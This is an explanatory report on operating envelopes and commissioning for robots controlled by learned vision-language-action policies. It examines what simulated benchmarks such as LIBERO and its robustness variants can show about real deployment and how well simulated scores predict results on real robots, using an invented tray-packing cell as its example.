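# Operating envelopes and commissioning for robots that use learned policies: what benchmark results can and cannot establish

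## Learned robot controllers and the decision to let them run

A learned policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and often a written instruction, and it outputs motion commands. Engineers train it on recordings of people steering a robot through a task, or let it improve by trial and error, often in simulation. The most capable policies for handling objects are vision-language-action (VLA) models (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). A VLA starts as a network trained on images and text, and further training on robot data teaches it to output actions.

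Some of these policies already run in commercial warehouses. The Warsaw robotics firm Nomagic has deployed a VLA in its customers' warehouses and says that its robots now stall for human help about half as often (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). The logistics company GXO aims to deploy up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*). Someone has to decide what counts as a successful trial, under which conditions the robots may then run, and when they must stop. Those stated conditions form the robot's operating envelope. Commissioning is the set of checks and trials by which a site accepts an installed robot for use.

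### From camera image to motion

Control runs in a loop. Cameras and joint sensors supply an observation, and the policy uses it and the instruction to compute an action chunk, a short sequence of targets for the arm and gripper. A low-level controller, which is conventional software, then works out the motor commands that bring the joints to each target in turn. The arm's movement changes the scene, the cameras record the result, and the policy computes the next chunk. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that completing a task depends on the physical effects of this cycle, not just on a plausible sequence of actions.

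Large networks are slow, so policies predict actions in chunks of several at once, which keeps the arm moving between runs of the network. According to *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the meaning of a scene changes roughly once a second, while reactive control needs 20 to 50 updates a second. The policy in *ScaleVLA* (2026) predicts 16 steps at a time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the robot carries out eight of them before the policy predicts again. At 20 commands a second, those eight steps take 0.4 seconds. In a simple loop of this kind, images recorded during that time do not affect the motion, and a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about half a metre.

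Whoever deploys the policy chooses how much of each chunk to carry out, as *Rho* (2026) notes. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Act on the Low Frequencies*, had a VLA replan after half of each chunk, the number of calls to the policy about doubled and success on one LIBERO suite fell. Delay also affects success. When Yang and colleagues refreshed the large model's reading of the scene only every two seconds, success on another suite was 61.4% without their corrections and 95.5% with them. A score therefore describes the policy together with its timing settings, the computer it runs on and, if that computer is a remote server, the network connection.

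Many current policies are also random by design. In flow matching, a common training method, engineers blend a demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise *ε* as (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*, where *τ* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all demonstration). The network learns the direction *A* − *ε*, which leads from the noise to the demonstration. At run time it starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction until it reaches a chunk, which takes *ScaleVLA* four steps. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out that when the observation, instruction and network are held fixed, the noise alone determines the result. Two attempts from the same starting position can therefore differ for no reason visible in the scene.

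### Why nobody can read the motion in advance

A conventional industrial robot program lists the arm's positions and speeds in order, with conditions such as "wait until the sensor detects a part". A second engineer can read the program, check in a simulator that no position lies beyond the guards, and step the arm through the sequence at low speed before anyone lets it run. Some programs use a camera to locate the part, so the motion varies from cycle to cycle, but it still follows a rule that one person wrote and another can check.

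A learned policy contains no such rule in readable form. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusted until the outputs resembled the demonstrations. The demonstrations show what a person did in particular situations. Neither they nor any engineer's instructions specify what the arm should do with a part that lies upside down in glare, but the network will still output some motion. The policy therefore has no specification of what the machine will do for each input that somebody could check beforehand. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* argues that earlier schemes for judging readiness largely assumed systems with explicit specifications or fixed operating assumptions, and that robots that run on VLAs have neither.

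Vision-language-action (VLA) policies remain highly sensitive to an object's shape, position and appearance, to lighting, and to the wording of the instruction. Agia warns that designers may find the resulting failures difficult or impossible to foresee. Failures are also hard to explain afterwards. Gao and colleagues take the case of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the motion may have come too late. The missed grasp looks the same in each case, and an engineer cannot trace it to a particular line of code in the policy.

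Engineers can put limits around a learned policy. A fence, or a speed cap that does not depend on the policy, works regardless of what the policy outputs. Within those limits, the main way to find out how the robot moves is to run the policy many times and watch.

### An invented example: the tray-packing cell

The following example and its figures are invented. A small factory packs machined parts, using one robot arm to move them from a tote (an open plastic bin) to a tray. The arm runs on a VLA that its vendor has fine-tuned (trained further) on demonstrations of this job. It makes 600 picks a shift, beside a walkway that staff use all day. The vendor quotes a 97% success rate on a simulated benchmark.

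If each pick in the factory had a 97% chance of success, about 18 of the 600 would fail in an average shift. Nothing so far justifies assuming that rate, because it was measured on simulated tasks, and the factory has real parts and its own lighting. The estimate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. In some, the gripper might close on air, while another might leave a steel part on the walkway.

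### Scores and permissions

The vendor's figure is based on rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a task by a policy, from a starting condition to success, failure or time-out. A success rate is the share of rollouts that meet a stated criterion under stated conditions, and it depends on both. For example, the same robot can have very different success rates for "part in the tray" and "part in the tray, right way up, within eight seconds". A benchmark fixes the tasks, the starting conditions and the criterion so that laboratories can compare policies.

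Outside the benchmark, the robot meets distribution shift, which means that conditions differ from those in which its policy was trained or tested. In the tray-packing cell, the cause could be a supplier's new coating, low afternoon sun through a window, or a cleaner who knocks the camera bracket. Agia cautions that shifts too small for a person to notice may take a policy outside the range where its training supports reliable behaviour, and that the policy shows little outward sign of this.

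The operating envelope addresses this problem in writing by stating the conditions under which a particular robot, with a particular policy, may run at a particular site. Researchers sometimes use a similar term differently. In Agia's dissertation, the "operational envelope" is the range of tasks and environments in which one can expect a policy to perform competently. Researchers try to widen that range, whereas a factory's operating envelope defines what is permitted, and a cautious factory will set it well within what the policy can do.

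The idea comes from automated driving, where it is called the operational design domain (ODD). Fraunhofer's *Narrow frame provides safety* explains that an accurate description of an automated driving feature needs both an ODD and a level of automation, as defined in the engineering standard SAE J3016. Its example is a parking feature specified as "Level 4, geo-fenced campus", which means the car may park itself without a driver ready to take over, but only on that campus. A British specification, PAS 1883, provides a vocabulary for describing ODDs, grouped into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (the things that move). Operating outside the ODD counts as unsafe even if nothing goes wrong. The car must continuously check whether it is still inside its ODD. If it leaves, it follows a fallback that its makers defined in advance, such as pulling into a roadside parking area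 and waiting for instructions.

The concept has to be broadened somewhat to cover robots in workplaces. Ando proposes a "site envelope" that includes the usual physical conditions as well as workflow rules, network quality, the density of people and the limits of the model. His example is a hospital delivery robot that is still on its map but outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed their routine. For the tray-packing cell, the equivalent might be a change of shift, when the walkway fills with people.

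### Failing at the task and causing harm

A policy can complete its task while doing something dangerous, or fail without hurting anyone. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) scores success and safety separately, based on whether the robot reached its goal and whether the robot or its surroundings were harmed. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) treats successful rollouts and safe rollouts as two sets and aims to raise the probability that a rollout belongs to both. Standard benchmarks mostly record only success. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) points out that under the usual scoring of BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated household benchmark, a robot loses no points for dropping the knife on the floor while slicing vegetables.

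*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It leaves existing simulated tasks unchanged but adds limits on what the robot may do while performing them. Violations included contact forces above 200 newtons, shifting a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees where the task did not require it. Fifteen of the eighteen policies tested on LIBERO succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each of those fifteen broke at least one limit in 18 to 28% of its rollouts.

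Across 18,000 rollouts, 58% of the failures and 22% of the successes broke a limit. But successes were so much more common that 3,324 of them broke a limit, compared with roughly 1,700 failures, so a review of only the failures would have missed most of the unsafe behaviour.

These rates count violations of limits that stand in for danger, in simulated scenes without people, so they are not injury rates. Nudging a salt shaker counts as a violation, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may get contact forces wrong. A small pilot on a real arm did find the same pattern, with 4 unsafe rollouts among 26 successes. In one simulated kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a limit, which suggests the task itself may be at fault. In a workplace, a result like that would be a reason to check the layout before retraining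 the policy.

In the tray-packing cell, a gripper that misses a part and tries again loses a few seconds. An arm that places the part correctly while its elbow swings over the walkway scores a success, but it may strike someone. When the arm cannot clear a failed pick by itself, a person has to come to the tote and do it. Failures that are harmless in themselves can therefore still raise the risk of injury if they bring people within the arm's reach eighteen times a shift.

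### Who knows what

Four parties usually have a hand in putting such a robot to work, though one company may fill several of the roles.

| Party | Role | What it usually knows | What it usually does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy developer | Trains the network | Training data, test scores, known weaknesses | The lighting, the parts and the people at a given site |
| Robot manufacturer | Builds the arm or humanoid | Reach, payload, stopping distances, built-in protective stops | Which policy, tool and task the robot will end up with |
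| Integrator | Combines robot, tool, policy, guards and workplace into a working application | Layout, camera positions, timing settings, guarding | What the training data covered, and how the site will change |
| Deployer | Puts the robot to work and answers for its use at the site | Daily routine, traffic on the walkway, variation in parts, cost of a stoppage | How the policy works, and the tests behind its score |

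The knowledge needed for a decision is therefore split among the parties, who often share only a single percentage. A trial at Mercedes-Benz, one of the closest real cases to the tray-packing cell, shows how little such a number can establish. Parada (2026) announced a new VLA from Google DeepMind in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026. Apptronik humanoids running it sorted loose metal brackets into containers on Mercedes production lines in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Because the trial used real parts in a working plant, it is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

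But the project is still a proof of concept, and *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts there were or what pace the line required. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. It also does not show what happened in the other 4% of attempts or who was standing nearby.

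Ando separates capability evidence, that a robot can do a task, from deployment evidence, that a site can install it, recover it after a fault, update it and keep it within bounds. The tray-packing cell's vendor has capability evidence, its 97% figure. The factory has to decide whether this arm may run next to this walkway, with which parts and in what light, and who has the authority to stop it.

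## What simulation benchmarks with controlled variation measure

A figure like the vendor's 97% usually comes from a simulator, a program that computes how an arm and the objects around it would move and draws what the robot's cameras would record. LIBERO is the best-known set of simulated tests for VLAs. Since 2025, several research groups have built harder versions of it that change chosen conditions, such as the light, the camera position or the wording of the instructions, by known amounts. Everything else stays the same, so a fall in the success rate can be traced to the change.

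### How LIBERO works, and why policies score above 95%

LIBERO contains 130 tasks, each with an instruction, a scene and demonstrations that people recorded by steering a simulated arm. Researchers usually test on 40 of these tasks, divided into four suites of ten that *DIVA* (2026) describes. The Spatial suite keeps the same objects and changes where the target stands, so two identical bowls may differ only in position. The Object suite changes which object the robot has to pick up. The Goal suite keeps the scene fixed and changes what the robot has to do, and each task in the Long suite combines several steps.

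The policy attempts each task 50 times from official starting states, as in *PAIR* (2026), for a total of 2,000 rollouts. A programmed check supplied with LIBERO, which *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) also uses, determines from the state of the simulated scene whether each rollout succeeded. No one has to watch the rollouts or reset the table between them.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a tuple *τ* = (*ℓ*, *O*, *E*, *p*₀, *G*), where *ℓ* is the instruction, *O* the objects, *E* the surroundings, *p*₀ the probability distribution of starting states, and *G* the check, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score estimates the probability that *G* = 1 at the end of a rollout whose starting state is drawn from *p*₀. The standard test changes only *p*₀ from training, and by so little that a person can hardly see the difference. A policy can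 therefore do well by reproducing the demonstrated motions with small corrections.

One policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 LIBERO rollouts, or 96.75%. *APT* (2026) classifies LIBERO as an in-distribution evaluation, meaning that training and testing share the same conditions. Such a score establishes that the policy learned the tasks. For the tray-packing cell, the equivalent would be a trial with the same parts used in the demonstrations, placed almost exactly where they were when the vendor recorded them.

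### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept the 40 tasks and varied seven things around them:

- Camera: they moved the external camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Robot: the arm started with different joint angles.
- Language: a language model rewrote the instruction, for example by adding irrelevant remarks or describing an object instead of naming it.
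- Light: colour, direction, highlights and shadows changed.
- Background: the walls and work surface took on new textures.
- Noise: blur, fog or distortion degraded the camera images.
- Layout: extra objects appeared, or the target had a new position and orientation.

They then ran ten published policies. Several are related to OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster fine-tuned version, OFT_w is OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera, and OFT_m was trained on all four suites together. π0 and π0-fast come from the company Physical Intelligence. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard test in the first column.

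| Policy | Standard | Camera | Robot | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
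| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average fall, in points | | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

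In the benchmark that Fei and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, six of the ten policies scored above 94% on the standard test. Three of those six, OFT_w, π0 and UniVLA, fell below 30% for at least one kind of change, while the other three stayed above 30% throughout. The paper's summary of the result, a fall from 95% to below 30%, is therefore true of only some policies.

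The results for each type of variation are more useful to a deployer than the headline result. When the external camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts, while the variant without a wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the external camera, and three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded 43 to 67% of the time. With both views blacked out, success was close to zero. An integrator could reasonably conclude that a wrist camera is worth having, at least as protection against problems with the external one.

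The total scores need more careful interpretation. Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 candidate variants and dropped those that all or most of their trial policies solved, which left 10,030. They also spread these fairly evenly over the seven kinds of change, a mix that no workplace has. In the tray-packing cell, the two most damaging changes would be rare because the camera is on a bracket and the arm returns to the same pose, but parts lie differently in the tote at every pick.

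### When objects move

In *LIBERO-Plus*, too, success fell sharply when the target was moved to a new position, whereas extra clutter lowered several policies' success only slightly. Fei and colleagues infer that the policies had learned where an object usually is more than how to recognize it.

In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction and the surroundings, and gave OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5 fifty attempts at every altered task. New colours and sizes mostly had little effect on success rates. When the objects were moved to other parts of the table, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to about zero in all four suites. π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on Goal, 20% on Spatial, 17% on Object and 8% on Long.

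Those averages also mislead, because they combine tasks with very different success rates. After the move, π0.5 averaged 38% on the ten Goal tasks, but it still completed four of them 88 to 98% of the time and never completed the other six. A deployer who receives only an average should ask for the results for each task, because a site may need only two or three of them.

π0.5 also shows how much depends on the choice of changes. On LIBERO-Plus it scored 84.6%, the best of fourteen models in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The same model therefore looks fairly robust on one descendant of LIBERO and fragile on another, though the trained versions may not have been identical. Moving objects to new regions is one of the main changes in LIBERO-PRO, whereas in LIBERO-Plus a shifted target is only part of one category in seven.

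Another benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, is meant to make such choices explicit. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* defines its three levels as conditions like those in training, new combinations, and new domains. π0.5 again came first, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% on new task combinations.

### Whether policies follow the instruction

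In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewriting the instructions lowered the ten policies' scores by 25 points on average, less than almost any other change. This could mean either that the policies understand language well or that they do not use it. Fei and colleagues suspected the latter and ran two further tests.

With the instruction left blank, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on the Object suite but worse on the Long suite. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene and the success check was changed to match, success fell nearly to zero. Told to put the butter in the basket, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they typed "xxx" as the instruction and the robot still fetched the salad dressing.

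But models do not always ignore instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0's average success fell to about 26%, with 43.4% on Object and 2.2% on Goal. The design of the suites explains much of the difference between them. All ten Goal tasks begin from the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. On Object, the scene alone can identify the task, so a policy trained on that suite had little need for the instruction.

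*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is built on the Goal suite for this reason. It contains 4,092 paraphrases of the suite's instructions and changes nothing else. The paraphrases vary the action ("fire up the stove"), the object ("turn on the cooktop") or both, and some are indirect ("the stove is still off"). Success fell in all seven configurations tested, by between 22.8 points (Xiaomi-Robotics-0, from 98.8% to 76.0%) and 51.9 points (VLA-Adapter, from 98.2% to 46.3%). Training on four times as many tasks made almost no difference.

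The object's name mattered most. Replacing it with a synonym lowered scores by 19.8 to 51.0 points, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues compared each failed motion with the average successful one, and counted it as a failure to identify the task if it differed from that average more than any successful motion did. By that measure, 80 to 96% of failures came from misidentifying the task rather than carrying it out poorly.

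They also devised a score called PRIDE that gives more credit for harder paraphrases. It starts from a distance,

PD = 1 − (*α* *S*_K + (1 − *α*) *S*_T),

where *S*_K measures how well the paraphrase preserves the key words, *S*_T how well it preserves the grammatical structure, and *α* is normally 0.5. A success earns PD and a failure earns nothing. VLA-Adapter's result came out 22% lower under PRIDE than as a plain success rate, which suggests that its successes were mostly on easy paraphrases.

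LIBERO-PRO also contains three paraphrases for each task, and they hardly affected the policies tested. The two benchmarks agree less than their descriptions suggest, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that a single number for language robustness would depend heavily on how the testers reworded the instructions. Paraphrases may not matter at all for the tray-packing cell if its software sends the same sentence at every pick, but a policy that ignored instructions would be a serious problem if the tote held two kinds of part.

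### Higher scores, and what training recovers

Scores have risen since these benchmarks appeared. The best of Fei and colleagues' original ten policies scored 69.6% on the finished LIBERO-Plus. In 2026, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* reported 85.31% on LIBERO-Plus for Physical Intelligence's open release OpenPI and 82.24% on LIBERO-Para for UnifoLM-VLA-0, both among the highest results published that year. Some of the improvement came without training for the test. The official procedure, which *StarVLA-α* (2026) follows, allows training on ordinary LIBERO data only, and the *RoboSeed* policy reached 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without any extra training.

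*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) raised the best score for a VLA on LIBERO-PRO from 0.53 to 0.72, and to 0.73 with a larger variant. Singh and Kanjilal trained the model on demonstrations in which they had moved and rotated every object, transferred tasks to other surroundings and paraphrased every instruction. The model also receives a list of objects and their positions alongside the images. The result is good evidence that such training works for the changes it includes. LIBERO-PRO tests much the same kinds of change, so the score does not show how the policy would perform under other kinds.

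Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, provide some evidence on that question. They disturbed π0 in 17 ways on LIBERO: five affected the commands to the arm, six the camera images, three the surroundings and three the instruction. They then retrained it to minimise

*L* = *L*_π0 + *L*_in + *L*_out.

The first term is π0's usual flow-matching error. For *L*_out, an algorithm searches for the small disturbance of the demonstrated actions that increases this error most, and the network trains on the disturbed actions too. For *L*_in, a program alters the image or instruction without changing the task, and the network has to produce the original action regardless. At training step *n*, the program picks the alteration *ω* with the highest value of

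*r*(*ω*) + *α*√(log *n* / *N*(*ω*)),

where *r* is the extra error that the alteration causes and *N* the number of times the program has used it. The first part favours harmful alterations, and the second brings back those that it has seldom tried. This selection matters. When the researchers chose alterations at random, average success was 61.8%, slightly worse than with no robustness training.

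Average success under the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbances hardly changed (96.0% before, 95.5% after). The training therefore recovered about 42% of the success lost to the disturbances. The gains varied widely by disturbance. With dead pixels in the image, success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. With errors in the commands to the arm, average success rose only from 44% to 53%. Under an external push on the arm, which the training had not included, π0 succeeded 37.1% of the time and the retrained policy 40.8%, a recovery of about 6% of the lost success.

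Retraining by Fei and colleagues gave a similar result. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT_m on more than 20,000 trajectories with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, instructions, image noise and clutter. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Under camera changes it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, where the training angles differed from the test angles by 5 degrees. They had not varied the robot's starting pose in training, and success when the pose changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. In both studies, retraining helped a little with the change it had left out, but that change remained a serious weakness.

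A deployer may not need much new training to adapt a policy to a new camera position. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, adapting a policy to new viewpoints by adjusting about 4,000 parameters raised its success on LIBERO from 48.5% to 87.1%.

### Several changes at once

Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but a factory can have low sun, a new coating and a knocked bracket at the same time. If a policy keeps 90% of its successes under each of seven changes, and the effects are independent, it would keep 0.9⁷, or about 48%, under all seven together.

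Multiplying success rates measured under separate changes assumes that the changes affect the policy independently. Fei and colleagues tested this assumption for OpenVLA-OFT with 2,000 trials for each of six changes and each of the fifteen pairs. Success was 85.75% with a new background and 57.30% with a moved camera. The product of these rates is 49%, but the measured rate with both changes was 37.70%. All fifteen pairs had success rates below the product of their single rates, and the interaction was statistically significant for twelve. For this policy, at least, multiplying separate results would overstate performance under combined changes.

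Testing every combination is impractical even in a simulator. Seven factors with five settings each give 78,125 combinations, which would take about 3.9 million rollouts at 50 per combination. A site can instead test the combinations it expects. For example, if low sun occurs only on the late shift, when the parts come from one supplier, those conditions belong in the same test.

Even a longer list of factors would miss some changes, because somebody has to think of each one. The camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, for instance, apply to the external camera, so a policy could score well on them and still fail when a cable pulls the wrist camera out of line. An oily film on the machined parts would also fall outside all seven categories.

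### What the success check leaves out

LIBERO counts a trial as a success if the goal condition is met at the end, so a robot that knocks over a bottle on its way to the plate still succeeds if the bowl ends up in the right place. *SafeVLA-Bench* adds the contact and tilt limits described earlier because the ordinary check misses such events. Robustness tests that reuse LIBERO's check miss them too. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues show an arm colliding with a distractor object, but the score does not report collisions separately, so a policy could become more robust by this measure without becoming safer.

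The scenes also contain no people, so nobody reaches into the tote, walks past or leaves a trolley in the way. The simulations represent wear only roughly. Guo and colleagues added errors to the arm's commands to stand in for noisy or worn actuators, and a constant offset reduced π0's success to 23.0%, but they did not simulate a gripper pad losing its grip over months. Each rollout also starts from a prepared scene, whereas in the factory a failed pick leaves a disturbed tote for the next one.

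Benchmarks of unsafe instructions test a model's judgement of requests. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV, for example, presents a model with written or pictured situations and tests whether it recognises that an instruction or action would be undesirable. A good result is not evidence that a robot arm will keep clear of somebody's hand while it carries out a harmless request. LIBERO does not test this judgement, because its tasks include no request that a robot ought to refuse.

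### What a deployer can infer from a score

A large drop in performance shows a sensitivity worth checking at the site. If the tray-packing vendor's policy fails in simulation when the camera turns by 5 degrees, the integrator can turn the real camera by 5 degrees, with the walkway closed, and repeat the picks. Depending on the result, the integrator might fit a stiffer bracket or check the camera's position daily. The integrator can't predict the failure rate in the factory from the simulation without knowing how often the camera moves and how closely the simulated arm resembles the real one.

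Some simulated failures are artefacts. The simulator may render glare badly or model friction incorrectly, or an altered scene may make the task impossible because the target is out of view or beyond the arm's reach. A person can often tell a hard variant from an impossible one by steering the simulated arm through the scene. Kim and colleagues caution that the weaknesses they found still need to be confirmed on physical robots.

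A high score shows only that the policy usually succeeded at the tested tasks, as judged by one success check, when the listed factors varied within the tested ranges. A deployer can ask the vendor for the tasks, success check, factors and ranges. For example, a factory can interpret "85% on LIBERO-Plus" better if it knows that the figure includes camera movements the factory will prevent and leaves out parts it will handle every day.

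Despite these limits, simulation benchmarks allow controlled comparisons that site trials cannot. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) pairs every disturbed rollout with an undisturbed one that has the same task and random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's random choices). In a factory, the light, the parts and the people would all have changed between two such attempts. Across 93,800 rollouts and 22 kinds of disturbance, the pairing showed that distracting instructions almost eliminated success for two policies, while motion blur was especially damaging to another.

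Simulation also allows tests that would be unwise on real equipment. Guo and colleagues left out the external pushes when they moved to a physical arm because the pushes could have damaged it. When the vendor sends the factory a new version of its policy, both versions can be tested on the same 10,000 altered scenes before the new one is loaded onto the robot. If success under low light has dropped by 20 points, the factory has a reason to keep running the old version while the vendor investigates.

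## How well simulated results predict results on real robots

If a new version of the tray-packing policy scores 20 points lower in a simulator, the factory needs to know whether the real arm will get worse too. Researchers test this by running the same policies on matching tasks in a simulator and on real robots and comparing the scores. In the best recent studies, ranking policies by their simulator scores mostly gives the right order. Simulator scores predict a policy's success rate on a real robot less accurately, and a factory needs to know that rate before it can accept the policy.

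### Three measures of agreement

Suppose that researchers test *N* policies, and that policy *i* has success rate *S*_i in simulation and *R*_i on the real robot. The Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ(*S*_i − *m*_S)(*R*_i − *m*_R) / √(Σ(*S*_i − *m*_S)² × Σ(*R*_i − *m*_R)²),

where *m*_S and *m*_R are the average simulated and real rates. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The Spearman rank correlation uses the same formula but replaces each success rate with its rank, so it depends only on the order of the policies.

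Spearman's measure treats all mistakes in the order alike, although it matters little if a simulator swaps two policies that are equally good. Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced a measure that accounts for this in 2024, together with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes built to resemble particular real test scenes. For each pair of policies, the rank violation *V*(*i*, *j*) is |*R*_i − *R*_j| if the simulator puts the two in the wrong order, and 0 if it does not. The mean maximum rank violation is

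MMRV = (1/*N*) Σ_i max_j *V*(*i*, *j*).

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV averages each policy's largest violation. For three policies with real success rates of 90%, 60% and 55%, MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03, if the simulator swaps the last two, and 0.20 if it swaps the first two. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

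Many comparisons include only three to five policies, which makes all three measures unreliable. With three policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. The results also depend on which policies are chosen, because it is easier to rank a poor, a middling and an excellent policy than three good ones.

### What recent comparisons found

Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and ran existing policies in them without further training. They compared the policies' simulated success at picking up objects with the results of 752 real attempts from RoboArena, a network of evaluators who test policies on real arms. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation was 0.98. The simulated scenes were not copies of the evaluators' rooms, so the agreement did not depend on rebuilding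 each real scene.

However, a simulated pick succeeded if the object rose by at least a centimetre, whereas RoboArena gives partial credit. Because of this difference in scoring, the result is good evidence about the order of the policies but weak evidence about their exact success rates. There were fewer real attempts at opening and closing drawers, doors and similar objects. The correlations for these tasks were still positive, but the error bars were wider.

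Even the difference between policies depended on the wording of the instruction. π0's success rate was within 1% of π0.5's when the instruction used verbs that were common in the training data, but the gap was 14% when it used less common verbs. A deployer comparing two vendors' policies should therefore test both with the instruction that the robot will receive at work.

In *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the robotics company X Square Robot compared tasks instead of policies. It trained one policy only on real data and tested it on eight tasks, so the correlation measured whether tasks that were hard for the real robot were also hard in simulation. The company reproduced the real test booth in simulation, including its lights and objects, and adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded commands to within millimetres.

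For five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. It fell to 0.74 when the company added three tasks that need precision, such as sliding a ring onto a rod. The company's headline correlation of 0.84 also covers all eight tasks, but it compares progress scores, which give credit for each completed stage.

Recordings of the attempts help explain the drop. Success rates for putting a spoon in a bowl were fairly close, at 100% in reality and 80% in simulation, but the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one typically needed many tries, ten in the example shown. In another task, placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation, where a failed placement could fold the legs of the glasses and the policy could not recover.

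Repeated tries concealed a simulator error in the spoon task. A deployer can look for such errors by comparing the number of tries and the time taken, as well as the final result, between simulation and the real robot. In a packing cell with an eight-second limit, a pick that took ten tries would probably count as a failure.

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a real workspace from a short hand-held video and tested three policies on two tabletop tasks. The correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99, and MMRV was zero for both tasks. However, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in five of the six comparisons, and equal to it in the sixth. Each gap is only one or two trials out of 15, but chance is a less likely explanation because all five gaps are in the same direction. Each correlation also rests on only three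 points, which would give 0.98 or more about 6% of the time even if simulated and real scores were unrelated.

In the reconstruction, only the robot, the movable objects and a ground plane have simulated physics. Everything else is a background image, so a simulated arm could pass through a shelf in that image without registering a collision. The numbers above do not capture this limitation. In the tray-packing cell, the guard rail and the edge of the tote would need simulated physics too.

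Some newer simulators contain no physics program. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a network to predict the next camera image from recent images and the robot's actions. The policy chooses an action based on the predicted image, the network predicts the next image, and the cycle repeats. For each real task, one person spent about six hours recording the robot as it moved objects. Learning from recordings makes rope and piles of small pieces easier to simulate, because nobody has to specify how they behave.

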